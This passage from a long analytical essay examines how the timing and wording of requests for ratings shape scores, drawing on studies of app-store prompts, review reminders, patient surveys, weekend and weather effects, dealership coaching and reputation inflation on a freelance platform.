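- **Babbel.** Google's *Babbel increases ratings volume by 64% with In-App Review API* reports that the daily average rose by 0.11 stars when Babbel began prompting after lessons. The comparison covers 19 days on either side of the change, with no control group, in an article that promotes Google's own tool. If the existing ratings continued as before, the extra ones averaged about 0.28 stars higher.
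- **Apptentive.** This vendor's analysis, as quoted by Jones, in *Unlocking the data behind the iOS Rating Prompt*, found that apps using Apple's prompt received 32 times as many ratings per day. Business 2 Community reports that 90% of apps saw their average rise, and that the average rating increased by 20%. These figures measure the effect of having a prompt at all, whatever its timing.
- **Keepsafe.** Jones, who worked there, built a replica of Apple's prompt to get data that Apple does not share, which he notes is against Apple's current rules. In the best-performing version, 13.5% of users rated the app, with an average of 4.7. Blocking the prompt for a week after a crash produced a "small but significant" rise in the average, but he gives no number.
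- **7 Minute Workout.** Hall (2025), in *When to Ask for App Ratings*, found that this exercise app collected ratings faster when it asked after a workout than at the end of onboarding. He reports no change in the score.

Only the Keepsafe crash rule tests how timing affects the score, and nobody in this group compared prompting after a success with prompting at a random moment. That comparison is hard to run on an iPhone because an app can't detect which users rated it, so Jones used a replica. It is safe to expect a success trigger to raise the score, but the size of the rise is unknown, and a vendor's best-case figure isn't a reliable estimate of it.

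An app can have a high average rating even when many of its written reviews are complaints. The average rating from Jones's replica was 4.7, but 68% of the written reviews that came through it gave one to three stars. Of the people who gave one star, 12.2% went on to write a review, compared with 0.05% of those who gave five.

### Why resets and recent ratings matter

A large stock of old ratings protects an average from a short burst of new ones. Suppose an app has 10,000 ratings averaging 3.9, and success-triggered prompts add 2,000 averaging 4.6. The new average is

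**(10,000 × 3.9 + 2,000 × 4.6) / 12,000 = 4.02**

The new ratings make up a sixth of the total, so the average moves by a sixth of the 0.7 difference. The developer would need 60,000 new ratings to reach an average of 4.5.

The same 2,000 ratings have a much larger effect when the store gives old ratings less weight or discards them. Apple displays a simple average but lets a developer reset it when releasing a new version. Google gives more weight to recent ratings and doesn't allow resets, according to Lähteenlahti. The factor of five below is only an illustration.

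| How the store treats the old ratings | Displayed average |
|---|---|
| Counts all ratings equally | 4.02 |
| Counts each new rating five times | 4.25 |
| Drops the old ratings after a reset | 4.60 |

The last figure assumes that no other ratings arrive. If 500 users also volunteered ratings averaging 3.9 after the reset, the average would be 4.46, still far above the 4.02 that the same prompts produced without a reset. A score that covers only a recent period, such as Steam's 30-day score, can change just as fast.

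Apple used to reset an app's average rating at every update. Leyden found in *Platform Design and Innovation Incentives* that, for nearly a decade, this policy discouraged developers from updating their apps. Apple ended it in 2017, and developers can now keep a good average and drop a bad one. Apple recommends resetting sparingly, because an app with few ratings may put off potential users. Prompting after a success makes this less of a concern, since an app with many active users can rebuild its count quickly. Written reviews remain after a reset, so readers can still find earlier complaints.

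Apple also calculates a separate average for each territory, so relatively few new ratings can shift an app's average in a small market even without a reset. If an app has 100 ratings averaging 3.9 in one territory, another 200 averaging 4.6 would raise its average there to 4.37.

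## How delay, day of the week and mood change scores

A prompt that appears only after a user succeeds at something ties the timing of the request to a good experience, so its results cannot show the effect of timing alone. Timing can change which ratings are collected (a selection effect), how people score the same experience (a reporting shift), or both. Asking people on randomly chosen days shows whether timing affects scores, and comparing several ratings from the same person shows whether that person's scores change.

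Most of the effects researchers have measured are a tenth of a star or less. Scores collected before people leave the building are about a third of a star higher than those collected later, but in those studies, who asked or how they asked usually changed along with the timing.

### Reminders after a day or after two weeks

*Ask for Reviews at the Right Time* (Jung, Ryu and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments with more than 300,000 customers of two South Korean online marketplaces, one selling tours and activities and the other selling clothes. Each experiment randomly chose which customers got an app notification reminding them to write a review, and how long after the trip or purchase it arrived. The other customers got no reminder.

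The clothing figures below are from the researchers' own summary, *Wait Just a Minute* (2024). The travel figures for the next day are from W. P. Carey School of Business' *Seeking reviews from online buyers?* (2023), and the rounded ones for longer delays from Near Media's *When Is the Right Time to Ask for Customer Reviews?*

| Site and delay | Posted a review after a reminder | Posted a review without one |
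|---|---|---|
| Travel, next day | 6.32% | 12% |
| Travel, 5 days | 3% | 6% |
| Travel, 9 days | 3% | 2% |
| Travel, 13 days | 2% | 1% |
| Clothing, 16 to 30 hours | 7.31% | 7.78% |
| Clothing, 14 days | 2.16% | 1.32% |

A next-day reminder roughly halved the number of travel reviews. At nine days the reminder made no measurable difference, and at 13 days it brought in more reviews than sending no reminder. The clothing site showed a similar reversal, with a loss of 6% at the shortest delay and a gain of 64% at the longest. Because the base was very small, that 64% gain amounted to about eight extra reviews per thousand customers, while the next-day travel reminder reduced the number by about 57 per thousand. The travel count covers only one week, so some customers put off by the reminder may have written reviews later.

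The researchers explain the early loss by *psychological reactance*, the urge to resist when someone seems to be limiting your freedom. A customer who meant to write a review as a favor to others loses interest when the company demands it. After a week or two the pressure matters less, and the reminder mostly helps people who had forgotten. The loss was larger among younger buyers. This explanation fits the results, but the experiments did not measure annoyance directly, and people may also swipe away an early notification because they haven't yet worn the clothes.

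In *When to Ask Customers for Feedback*, Jung and colleagues report that reminder timing had a negligible effect on the ratings, sentiment and length of reviews, and only a slight effect on how specific they were. Nearly all the evidence comes from the clothing site. If its groups were of similar size, each early group wrote about 2,700 reviews, enough to detect a shift of about 0.05 stars. In the travel experiment, only about 65 people would have written a review after a next-day reminder, so a shift of a quarter of a star could have gone unnoticed.

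Brandes and colleagues found that extreme reviews became less common at both ends of the scale, which is compatible with a steady average. Han suggests that firms wanting more reviews find out how long customers usually take to write one unprompted, send no requests before then, and test delays of at least that length.

### Asking patients at the hospital or by post

Hospitals have studied delay for decades, and most of their studies found that patients give lower scores as time passes. Bjertnaes (2012), in *The association between survey timing and patient-reported experiences with hospitals*, noted that almost all of these studies were flawed because the researchers had also changed how they collected answers between the early and late surveys.

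A more recent trial, *Nurse management of minor problems in primary care emergencies*, has the same problem. Patients rated their care 9.56 out of 10 immediately after discharge and 8.75 in a telephone survey a month later. The drop could come from the delay or from the use of the telephone. The early survey also found a difference between the two kinds of care on trial, 9.81 against 9.33. A month later the scores were 8.8 and 8.6, a smaller difference that could be due to chance. So when patients are asked can affect a comparison between two services as well as the level of both scores.

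Two studies compared delays while keeping the survey method constant. A Swiss hospital mailed the same questionnaire to patients one, five or nine weeks after discharge and found little difference in satisfaction, though fewer people replied at nine weeks. Bjertnaes used a national survey of 10,912 Norwegian inpatients, who received their questionnaires by post between 1 and 41 days after going home. On three of the six scales (doctors, information about examinations, and organization), scores were about half a point out of 100 lower for each extra 5.7 days of delay. At that rate, a hospital that mailed three weeks later than another would score about two points lower on those scales. The patients' health mattered far more, with coefficients five to ten times as large.

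Some of the decline with time probably comes from who answers late. Norwegian patients who took longer to return the questionnaire gave lower scores on five of the six scales. In *Late response to patient-reported outcome questionnaires after surgery* (2013), Hutchings, Grosse Frie and colleagues compared 59,565 early and 20,735 late responders after hip or knee surgery and found that the late responders reported worse outcomes. The study measured health, not satisfaction, but patients who are recovering badly may be both slower to return a form and less pleased with the hospital. But in *Construction of a questionnaire measuring outpatients' opinion of quality*, people who answered at home gave similar scores whether or not they had needed a reminder.

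That outpatient study did find much higher scores among people who filled in the form at the hospital than among those who did so at home, and on-site surveys elsewhere show the same. *Real-time Patient Experience Surveys Lead to Better Scores* (Willner, 2025) compared emergency patients in Pennsylvania who answered a medical student's survey on a tablet before leaving with those who answered the hospital's mailed survey. Satisfaction with the care team averaged 83.0 out of 100 in person and 74.7 by post, while "I felt informed" scored 79.2 in person and 75.6 by post.

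Willner acknowledges that this was not a trial. Half of the patients the students approached declined, and several said this was because they were unhappy with their care. Only about 3% of eligible patients returned the mailed form, so both groups were small and self-selected. *Evaluation of patient satisfaction of an outpatient gastroscopy service* gives two more reasons why answers given on site run high. Patients may give answers that seem socially acceptable, or they may want to please the people treating them.

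The best test of on-site surveys is a New York State trial, *A randomized trial comparing mail versus in-office distribution* (Anastario, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2010). Three medical practices alternated weekly between handing out a questionnaire and mailing it, and the trial covered 2,477 patients of 15 clinicians. Handing out the form produced better scores, but staff gave it to only 74% of the patients who should have received one, and that share fell over time. Anastario and colleagues suspect that staff chose which patients got one. The size of the effect also differed between doctors, so a hospital couldn't correct for it by subtracting the same amount from every on-site score.

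The survey method can change scores even when the timing stays the same. In *Comparing Inpatient Satisfaction Collected via a Web-Based Questionnaire Self-Completion*, patients' scores averaged 68.9 when they answered online and 72.0 when an interviewer telephoned. The presence of an interviewer may therefore explain part of the apparent effect of asking early.

### Lower ratings at weekends

Bayerl, Schoenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *The Weekend Effect in Online Reviews*, compared nearly 400 million reviews on 33 platforms, including Amazon, Yelp and Glassdoor. Weekend reviews averaged 0.04 stars lower than weekday reviews. Weekend ratings were lower on 26 of the platforms and slightly higher on five. The gap was largest, at 0.33 stars, on kununu, a German site where employees review their employers. The researchers also surveyed staff at review platforms, who had expected weekend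 ratings to be higher, since people are generally in a better mood then.

Weekend experiences don't seem to be worse, apart from some crowding at restaurants. On a legal advice site, clients rated weekend and weekday consultations almost identically, 9.51 and 9.50 out of 10, but gave lower ratings when they wrote the review on a weekend. German public holidays allow a comparison between states on the same date, because October 31 is a day off only in some mostly Protestant states and November 1 only in some mostly Catholic ones. On October 31, employer reviews averaged 3.28 in the states with the day off and 3.52 in the others. On November 1, they averaged 3.26 in the Catholic states and 3.50 in the Protestant ones.

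Bayerl and colleagues then asked whether different people write on weekends or the same people write differently. About 64% of reviewers had posted only on weekdays, 17% only on weekends, and 19% on both. Weekend-only reviewers averaged 0.053 stars below weekday-only reviewers. Those who posted at both times gave ratings 0.027 stars lower on weekends than on weekdays. The researchers conclude that weekend ratings are lower mainly because different people post then. They add that weekend-only reviewers on Amazon mention friends and family a little less often, and that those on Yelp and the Chinese site Dianping have fewer friends on the site.

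Selection may explain less of the 0.053 gap than that comparison suggests. Anyone who has written only one review counts as a weekend-only or weekday-only reviewer, so the gap also includes any effect of the weekend on a person's own ratings. If the weekend lowers everyone's ratings by 0.027, as in the mixed group, selection accounts for only about half of the gap. The Amazon data fit this reading. Among Amazon reviewers with at least two reviews, weekend-only reviewers gave ratings 0.02 lower than weekday-only reviewers, the same as the drop within people who reviewed at both times.

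These findings concern when people wrote reviews. A firm controls only when it asks for them, so Bayerl and colleagues ran two experiments that randomized the day of the request.

- **Paid survey panel.** They recruited 1,000 American participants and invited half on a Wednesday and half on a Saturday to rate a restaurant, a hotel and a piece of software. The averages were 4.12 and 4.07, a gap that chance alone could easily produce (p = 0.33). More people answered on Wednesday, 380 against 281, and the Saturday group had written fewer reviews in the past.
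- **Software review site.** They emailed 12,500 users of the German site OMR Reviews, half on a Wednesday and half on a Saturday. Only 70 wrote a review. The Wednesday ratings averaged 8.03 out of 10 and the Saturday ones 7.61 (p = 0.41).

Both differences are in the expected direction, but neither experiment was large enough to detect an effect of this size. The researchers calculate that they would have needed 30,000 to 40,000 reviews in one and 3,000 respondents in the other. The panel shows that the day of the request changes who responds. The day probably also changes the score, but this has not been established.

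Bayerl and colleagues advise firms to send requests only on weekdays, but this would hardly matter for most firms. If two-sevenths of a firm's reviews arrive on weekends and run 0.04 stars lower, moving them all to weekdays raises the average by about 0.01. Bayerl and colleagues also suggest that platforms identify habitual weekend reviewers from their history and consider this when choosing whom to ask. That would mean choosing recipients by the score they are likely to give, which differs little from review gating.

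Weekend reviews affect average ratings more when a product has few reviews. According to Bayerl and colleagues, up to 6% of products with three or four reviews would gain at least half a star without their weekend reviews. That figure includes only the gains, and removing reviews at random from such short lists would also raise some averages and lower others.

### Rain and passing mood

Ratings also fall when it rains. Brandes and Dover (2022), in *Offline Context Affects Online Reviews*, matched hotel reviews with the weather where the reviewer lived and found 6.5% more reviews on rainy days, with scores 0.1 points lower. The data covered 12 years, 3 million bookings and 340,000 reviews, according to the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, where Dover works. According to their explanation, quoted by Augustin in *Research Design Connections*, bad weather puts people in a worse mood and leaves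 them more time to write. Reviews from rainy days were less cheerful, longer and more detailed.

The extra reviews alone probably don't explain the lower scores. To lower the average by 0.1, the extra 6.5% would have to score about 1.6 points below the rest. More likely, either people who would have written anyway gave lower scores in the rain, or more disappointed guests wrote while some contented ones stayed silent, so that the mix of reviewers changed more than the 6.5% increase suggests.

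The idea that mood affects judgments of satisfaction is much older. In *Mood, Misattribution, and Judgments of Well-Being* (1983), Schwarz and Clore telephoned people on sunny and rainy days and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. People reported more satisfaction on sunny days, but not if the interviewer had first mentioned the weather. Schwarz and Clore concluded that people use their current mood as evidence about their lives unless something reminds them that the mood has another cause. The study became a standard reason to distrust satisfaction surveys, although it had fewer than a hundred respondents.

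Larger studies have not confirmed the earlier finding that good weather and good moods raise people's ratings of life satisfaction. In *Does Life Seem Better on a Sunny Day?* (2013), Lucas and Lawless used survey answers from more than a million Americans over five years and found no reliable link between the day's weather and life satisfaction. In *The Effect of Mood on Judgments of Subjective Well-Being* (2017), Yap and colleagues ran nine tests with bigger samples than the original study and found effects that were much smaller and mostly not statistically significant.

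These failures don't settle the matter for ratings. People have thought about their lives for years and may have a stable answer ready, while a hotel guest choosing between three and four stars has less to go on. But the survey interviewers also chose whom to call, while the hotel guests decided for themselves whether to write a review. If the weather mainly affects who writes, its effect would appear in reviews but not in surveys, which is the pattern in the data. The weekend result also counts against mood as the main cause, since people are happier on weekends but give lower ratings then.

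### Why the end of an episode counts for more

The order of events within an experience has a better-documented effect than mood brought in from outside it. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues had 32 students hold a hand in painfully cold water. One trial lasted 60 seconds at 14°C. The other consisted of the same 60 seconds followed by 30 more, during which the water warmed slightly, to 15°C, but still hurt. When the students had to choose one trial to repeat, about two-thirds picked the longer one, even though it involved more pain.

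In *Memories of Colonoscopy* (2003), Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman studied 682 colonoscopy patients. For a randomly chosen half, the doctor left the tip of the instrument in place for up to three extra minutes at the end, which was uncomfortable but less painful than what came before. Those patients rated the unpleasantness of the whole examination 4.4 out of 10, compared with 4.9 for the others.

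The usual explanation is the *peak-end rule*, the idea that people judge an experience by a few remembered moments, above all the most intense one and the last one, rather than by adding up every minute. The end is the freshest memory, and in a service it is often informative because the customer then finds out whether the problem is solved. Alaybek and colleagues (2022) pooled 174 results and found a correlation of 0.58 between overall judgments and the average of the peak and the end, while duration had almost no effect. The plain average of all the moments predicted judgments about as well, so the rule is only a useful approximation.

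A hotel stay ends at checkout, but an app sets where a session ends for rating purposes by choosing when to show the prompt. Suppose a user would score the five steps of a session 3, 4, 3, 5 and 3, an average of 3.6, but rates the session by averaging the best step so far with the latest one. A prompt after the last step would get a rating of 4, and a prompt after the fourth step would get a 5.

One star is an upper limit for this example, since real judgments also depend on the other steps and an app-store rating covers months of use. Asking at a good ending still helps the rated party, because the pleasant moment gets extra weight and the user rates before anything later can go wrong. A customer who rates a repair while the technician is packing up doesn't yet know whether it will last. Some of the gain would remain if the request came later, because people remember good endings. That part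 is due to how the experience ended, not when the request was made.

None of the rating studies measured how large the effect is in practice. The closest test, on Hall's exercise app, showed no change in the score.

### How much of the effect is selection

The studies use different scales, so the effects below are in stars. A five-star scale spans four stars, so one point on a 100-point scale equals 0.04 stars.

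| Change in timing | Effect on the average, in stars | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing reminder a day after purchase, compared with none (Jung and colleagues) | Negligible | Slightly fewer reviewers |
| Review written on a weekday, not a weekend (Bayerl and colleagues) | +0.04 | Who wrote |
| Hospital survey mailed a week earlier (Bjertnaes) | +0.02 to +0.03 on three of six scales | Nothing by design, but hospitals differed in their delays |
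| Patient answered before leaving, not by post (Willner) | +0.33 | Who asked, how, and who agreed to answer |

The rain effect of 0.1 points is left out because the scale of those hotel ratings may have differed.

Selection contributes in every row where the score moved, but its share is uncertain. It explains perhaps half of the very small weekend effect. It may explain much of the decline with delay in hospital surveys, since slow responders tend to be less satisfied. The evidence of selection is direct for on-site surveys, where unhappy patients refused and staff skipped a quarter of the people they should have asked. No study has separated selection from the effect of having a person there waiting for an answer. Willner proposes a trial that would compare asking early with and without a person present.

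A rated party that can choose only when to ask for ratings can therefore do little to change its score. It gains far more when choosing the time also lets it choose which people to ask and which experiences they rate.

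## When staff ask customers for a top score

Staff who cannot choose which customers get a survey, or when, can still tell customers how to answer. This coaching ranges from a sign in an Uber to a plea from a salesperson whose bonus is at stake. In experiments, requests for a top score made people less satisfied and less loyal. The most likely reason staff keep making them is that a customer who resents the request may still give the score, or may not answer at all, and either is better for the employee than an honest 8.

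### What staff say to customers

Most of the reported cases come from car dealerships. A salesman told Mark Davidson, who was buying a minivan, "If we don't get a perfect score, I'm hosed", according to *Customer surveys are everywhere. Is that a good thing?*, a report by the Los Angeles radio station KPCC. Davidson had no complaint about the service but disliked the guilt trip. A technician at a Honda dealership in Tennessee told a regular customer that his colleagues regarded anything below a perfect score as "terrible", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Customer surveys have taken over the world*. The customer had already bought several cars there and meant to buy more, but he stopped answering the surveys.

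Some staff offer something in return, like the car salesman who promised Vivek Astvansh, a business professor, free floor mats for a positive rating. Others display the request to all customers. A consultant in Marketplace's *Hey, will you give me a 10?* (2016) recalled hotel workers who wore pins that read "Give me a 10", and KPCC photographed a sign in an Uber with a request for five stars.

Call-centre workers face the same pressure but have less to offer customers. Adriana Bourgeois earned $10 an hour answering AT&T billing calls at an outsourcing firm. She told the Los Angeles Times that callers were angry with the company but could only express it by rating the employee poorly. She and her colleagues learned to present a rebate as a special favor, though every caller received it.

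American Banker's *When bankers lobby customers for praise, customer service loses* describes the columnist's experience of buying a car. A salesperson explained that an unanswered survey carried no penalty, but any answer below 10 would reduce the salesperson's pay. One of the staff said they would prefer no survey to an imperfect one. The columnist could think of several things that had not been perfect, and declined the survey.

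At the extreme, staff fill in the survey themselves. Subaru sued a dealership in Santa Ana, California, over hundreds of falsified surveys. Salesmen had allegedly sent customers' surveys to their own email addresses and given themselves top marks.

### Why a 9 can count as a failure

Matt Jones sold cars for 12 years and now writes for the car-shopping site Edmunds. His *Why Car Salespeople Beg for Top Customer Survey Scores* describes how survey scores affect dealerships and their salespeople. Carmakers survey buyers and turn the answers into a Customer Satisfaction Index score. A high score helps a dealership get popular models, and some carmakers use it to set the dealership's bonuses. Dealerships commonly set a target of 95% or more for each salesperson. A salesperson who misses the target for the month will probably lose a bonus that can exceed a third of their earnings.

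Six surveys at 95% and one at 90% average 94.3%, which misses the 95% target. If one survey scores *s* percent, it takes (95 − *s*) / 5 perfect surveys to bring the average back to 95%.

| Score on one survey | Perfect surveys needed to offset it |
|---|---|
| 90% (all nines) | 1 |
| 80% (all eights) | 3 |
| 50% | 9 |
| 20% | 15 |

A former sales manager told Edmunds that it could take 15 perfect surveys to make up for one bad one, which is consistent with the bad survey scoring about 20%. Few salespeople get that many surveys in a month; the one in Jones's example received seven.

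Jones writes that an 8 or a 9 is essentially the same as a zero. That exaggerates the arithmetic, since one perfect survey makes up for a 90%, but it describes the bonus well because the salesperson either reaches the target or doesn't. It is fully true wherever a firm counts only perfect scores. The American Banker columnist encountered such a rule at a hotel, where the lobby manager asked for perfect scores to help her team win a company contest. A 9 would have helped the team no more than a 1. Staff under that rule gain most by winning over guests who would otherwise give a 9, and nothing by placating furious ones.

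The same stakes lead some salespeople to refuse customers. Jones told KPCC that he used to turn away buyers he expected to give him a bad evaluation, and the former sales manager did the same. This excludes some buyers from the ratings before they have any experience to rate. Other buyers promise a great score in return for a better deal. Employees also lose points for things they can't control. One of Jones's customers got on well with him but gave him a bad survey because a competing dealership had treated her poorly.

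Jones still thinks the surveys have improved service, and some evidence supports this. The Honda dealership learned from its surveys that customers disliked its shuttle van. It paid for Uber rides instead, and reported satisfaction rose. Problems like the shuttle van show up best in comments. Jones says written comments don't affect a salesperson's score, so he advises customers to put their complaints there.

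### How customers react to the request

The main experiment on spoken requests is *The Effect of Requests for Positive Evaluations on Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (2014), by Michael Jones, Taylor and Reynolds. Participants imagined dealing with a salesperson. Those whose salesperson asked for a positive evaluation rated their satisfaction with the encounter at 6.82 on a nine-point scale, compared with 7.23 for the others, according to Dawn's *Resist temptation to ask customers for glowing reviews* (2014). The 0.41-point difference equals about 0.2 stars on a five-star scale.

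The researchers explain the drop by psychological reactance, as Jung and colleagues did for early reminders. The request also made people less willing to buy again or recommend the business, but only those with a more internal *locus of control*, meaning they believe their own actions determine what happens to them. People who value their independence may most dislike being told what to answer.

Koukova, Wang and Isaac (2023), in *If you loved our product*, compared online retailers' neutral written requests for a review with *conditional* ones, which ask customers to leave a review only if it will be favorable. In one experiment, which two of the researchers describe in Lehigh Business' *Asking for Positive Online Reviews Can Backfire on Retailers* (2022), participants imagined that they had bought a humidifier that worked quickly and was easy to clean, but gurgled and had a bright light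 that disturbed their sleep. Half then saw an email that asked for a review, and the other half saw one that asked them to leave only a five-star review if they had loved the product. Everyone then rated the retailer's trustworthiness and said how likely they were to buy an electric toothbrush from it.

Across six experiments with more than 3,000 people, conditional requests made participants less loyal by making the retailer seem manipulative and untrustworthy. The settings ranged from a discount store to a farmers' market, and some experiments measured loyalty by whether people wanted the retailer's gift card. Loyalty fell even when the experience had been good. Rebecca Wang's explanation is that customers who see how a retailer collects its reviews start to doubt the reviews of its other products too.

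Two changes of wording reduced the damage. One presented the retailer as a small independent firm that relied on reviews to survive. The other invited customers with a problem to email the company, which would reply directly. The second message works much like review gating. It protects the retailer's reputation with the customer but doesn't help people who read the reviews.

Koukova and colleagues measured trust and loyalty but left open whether conditional requests bring in better reviews. They advise continuing to ask, but neutrally. In a separate set of more than 50,000 online reviews, 98% followed an email request, and 88% of the products would have had no reviews without those requests.

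Some requests for positive feedback don't seem to bother customers. American Marketing Association's *Want to Increase Sales?* (2017) describes a study of more than 27,000 retail customers. Those whose survey began by asking for positive feedback spent an average of $143.16 over the next year, compared with $132.25 for those who completed the survey without that question. The 8% difference held after the researchers allowed for past purchases and quality ratings. Customers who recall something that went well can still choose any score, which may be why the question did not backfire.

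Mentioning a survey too early may also lower ratings. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Asking for Trouble* reports that people who expected to evaluate a product or service rated it less favorably in nearly 90% of about 20 studies. A hotel clerk who hands out the feedback form at check-in could therefore lower the score even without asking for a 10.

### Coached car owners

J.D. Power's *Dealer Coaching of Customers is Not Widespread or Effective* (2004) has the largest set of figures from real customers. The market research firm surveyed more than 97,000 car owners about their dealer's service department and asked whether anyone there had tried to influence how they filled out a satisfaction survey. Only 6% said yes, and their satisfaction averaged 795 out of 1,000, compared with 867 for everyone else.

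Of the owners who reported coaching, 60% thought it had made no difference to their satisfaction and 20% said it had lowered it. That 20% averaged 660, so the other coached owners must have averaged about 829, 38 points below owners who weren't coached.

J.D. Power's Joe Ivers warned that a 72-point penalty could drop a top franchise to near the bottom of the rankings. A franchise would lose all 72 points only if it coached every customer. At the average coaching rate of 6%, it would lose about four points.

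The figures also don't show that coaching caused the lower scores. The share of owners who reported coaching doubled to 12% when the service was poor, for example when the dealer had not fixed the car the first time or did not have it ready as promised. Ivers thought some staff were trying to limit the damage from a problem they knew about. If one service visit in five went badly, 40% of coached owners would have had a bad visit, compared with 19% of the others. If a bad visit lowers an owner's score by 200 points, this difference alone would put the coached group's average about 43 points below the others', more than half of the gap. Unhappy customers may also be more likely to remember the request and resent it.

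Another problem is that J.D. Power calculated the 795 from its own survey, while the pressure on dealers came from the carmakers' surveys. An owner could have given the carmaker the 10 that the service manager begged for and then given J.D. Power an honest score. The figures are therefore weak evidence of whether coaching works on the survey that determines pay.

### Why staff still ask

Employees who plead for a 10 never find out what the customer would have given otherwise, so they can't easily notice a loss of 0.2 stars. They also get their bonus this month, while the dealership loses money years later when the customer buys the next car elsewhere. These reasons would explain why staff keep asking for top scores even if asking lowered their scores a little. Other explanations imply that asking raises them.

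One possible explanation is that an imagined request lacks the pressure of a real one. Participants in the 2014 experiment could be annoyed at a fictional salesperson whose pay didn't depend on their answer. Astvansh, who was offered floor mats, said he found it very hard to say no to a human being who had just served him. The hospital studies also found higher scores when someone collected the answer in person, although they asked only for a rating, not a good one. This explanation is limited because many car buyers answer the survey at home days later, without the salesperson there. *Marketer requests for positive post-purchase satisfaction evaluations* (Jones and Taylor, 2018) studied real requests by interviewing 11 consumers about 14 occasions when someone had asked them for a positive rating. Such a small group can describe its reactions but can't show how much the requests changed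 scores.

A simpler explanation is that coaching removes low scores. Suppose that 70 of a salesperson's 100 buyers would give a 10, 20 would give a 9 and 10 would give a 5. The average is 9.3, or 93%, which misses the 95% target. If the ten unhappy buyers agree to skip the survey, the average rises to 9.78 and the salesperson gets the bonus. This gain of 0.48 is slightly more than the loss in the 2014 experiment, which was equivalent to 0.46 on a scale from 1 to 10. Even if resentment of the plea lowered the remaining buyers' scores by that much, the average would be no lower than before.

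The reported cases support this. The columnist who heard that a missing survey would do no harm declined to fill one out, and so did the Honda customer who was tired of the pressure. The effect is like handing out surveys selectively, except that customers filter themselves out. It is also harder to detect, because a firm that expects only a quarter of its customers to answer won't notice a few more staying silent.

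### Reluctance to harm the person being rated

Davidson told KPCC that he would hesitate to give a low rating even after poor treatment, because he wouldn't want to get anyone fired. The best evidence that many people feel this way comes from an online labor market where employers hire freelancers for jobs such as programming or data entry. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022) studied more than ten years of its ratings. The detailed figures here are from the paper's 2020 draft.

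After each contract, employers publicly rated the worker from one to five stars. For a time, the platform also privately asked employers whether they would hire the same person again, and promised not to show the answer to workers or other employers. About 15% answered "probably not" or "definitely not", but fewer than 4% gave three stars or less in public. Of those who answered "definitely not", 28.4% publicly gave more than four stars. Almost nobody praised a worker in private while criticizing them in public.

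Those workers couldn't retaliate with a bad rating, because the platform revealed both sides' ratings at the same time. They could still complain or refuse further work, and a low score would make it harder for them to get other jobs. Filippas and colleagues built a model in which the employer feels part of that harm.

1. A share *θ* of workers is good. A good worker's job succeeds with probability *q*<sub>H</sub> and a poor worker's with the lower probability *q*<sub>L</sub>.
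2. The employer always gives a good rating after a success. After a failure, the employer can give a bad rating or lie.
3. Telling the truth is worth *b* to the employer. A bad rating reduces the worker's future pay by Δ*w*, and the employer feels a fraction *c* of that loss, which varies from one employer to another.
4. The employer tells the truth only if *b* is greater than *c* × Δ*w*.
5. Future employers know what share *p* of employers rates failures honestly, and they pay workers according to what a rating then reveals.

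The pay penalty for a bad rating is

**Δ*w* = *θ*(1 − *θ*)(*q*<sub>H</sub> − *q*<sub>L</sub>)² / (*k* − *p* × *k*²)**

where *k* is the chance that a randomly chosen worker's job fails.

Suppose half the workers are good and succeed at 80% of their jobs, while the other half are poor and succeed at 20%. If every employer were honest, a bad rating would cost the worker 0.36 of the value of a successful job. Let *b* be 0.09, for illustration, and let *c* be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Only the quarter of employers with *c* below 0.25 would then be willing to tell the truth, so universal honesty can't last. The market settles with 40% of employers honest about failures and a penalty of 0.225 for a bad rating. Half of all jobs still fail, but 80% of ratings are good.

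In this model, a plea increases *c*. When a salesperson explains that a 9 will cost them their bonus, the customer feels more of the loss. If pleading doubled the range of *c*, so that it ran from 0 to 2, honesty would fall to 22% and the share of good ratings would rise to 89%, although the work was no better. The customer might also enjoy the encounter less, as participants did in the 2014 experiment. In the earlier formula, coaching could lower *y*, the neutral score, and still raise the collected score through a large reporting shift *d*.

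In March 2015, after ten months of collecting private scores, the platform made a change that tested the model: it began to show each worker's average private score on their profile. It updated the average only after every five new scores, so workers couldn't tell who had given which. Private scores began to rise immediately, while the tone of the written comments hardly changed. If employers had been kind only because they feared retaliation, the change should have had little effect.

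Filippas and colleagues conclude that a wish not to harm the worker is enough to inflate ratings, even when the rater is anonymous. Another possible explanation is that workers started asking for good private scores once these mattered to them. In *Reputation Inflation*, an earlier version of the paper, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2019) note that the change gave workers a reason to encourage such scores. Workers can still ask for a good score before an anonymous rater answers, so the rise could reflect these requests as well as raters' reluctance to harm workers.

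### When five stars becomes the normal score

The average public score on the platform rose from 3.74 stars at the start of 2007 to 4.85 by May 2016, and the share of contracts with a perfect score rose from 33% to 85%. Average ratings also rose in the four other marketplaces for which Filippas and colleagues obtained data, including one for home rentals.

Scores could rise because the work improved or because raters lowered their standards, which the researchers call *reputation inflation*. To separate the two, they used the written comments as a second measure of satisfaction that was less prone to inflation. They trained a model to predict the star rating from the words of early reviews, then applied it to later ones. Its predictions estimate the scores that employers would have given alongside the same comments under the old standards.

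The actual average rose from 3.96 stars in early 2006 to 4.86 in early 2016, but the average predicted from the comments rose only to 4.25, so employers did seem somewhat happier. The researchers estimate that the remaining 0.61 of the 0.90-star rise, or 67.7%, came from lower standards. The 2022 article says only that "much of" the rise was inflation. *Reputation in the Long-Run* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2017), an earlier paper on the same question, put the share at 35–45% or more, so the exact percentage is less certain than the direction.

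The method understates inflation if employers also became more generous with words, writing "great" where they once wrote "good", and overstates it if they began to write blander comments for equally good work. Filippas and colleagues checked the result by comparing the ratings that accompanied identical phrases in 2008 and 2015. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. Selection is unlikely to explain much of the rise, because 81.8% of eligible employers left a rating.

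These figures suggest that the meaning of the scale has changed. A four-star rating raised a typical worker's score when the average was 3.74, but lowers it when the average is 4.85. A satisfied employer who doesn't want to harm the worker now has to give five stars, just as a satisfied car buyer has to give a 10. A salesperson who explains this to a customer may be correcting a misunderstanding as well as applying pressure. Matt Jones argues that carmakers take a perfect score to mean only that the buyer was happy overall. But only some customers hear the explanation, so two equally satisfied people may give a 10 and an 8. A firm could avoid this by printing the meaning of each score on the survey.

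The model only partly captures this change of meaning. With two possible ratings, the penalty for a bad one shrinks as lying spreads, from 0.36 to 0.225 in the example, because a good rating gives future employers less information. That explains why scores climb quickly and then level off, as they did on the platform, but not why a four-star rating should become more damaging over time. Explaining that requires a scale with more than two ratings.

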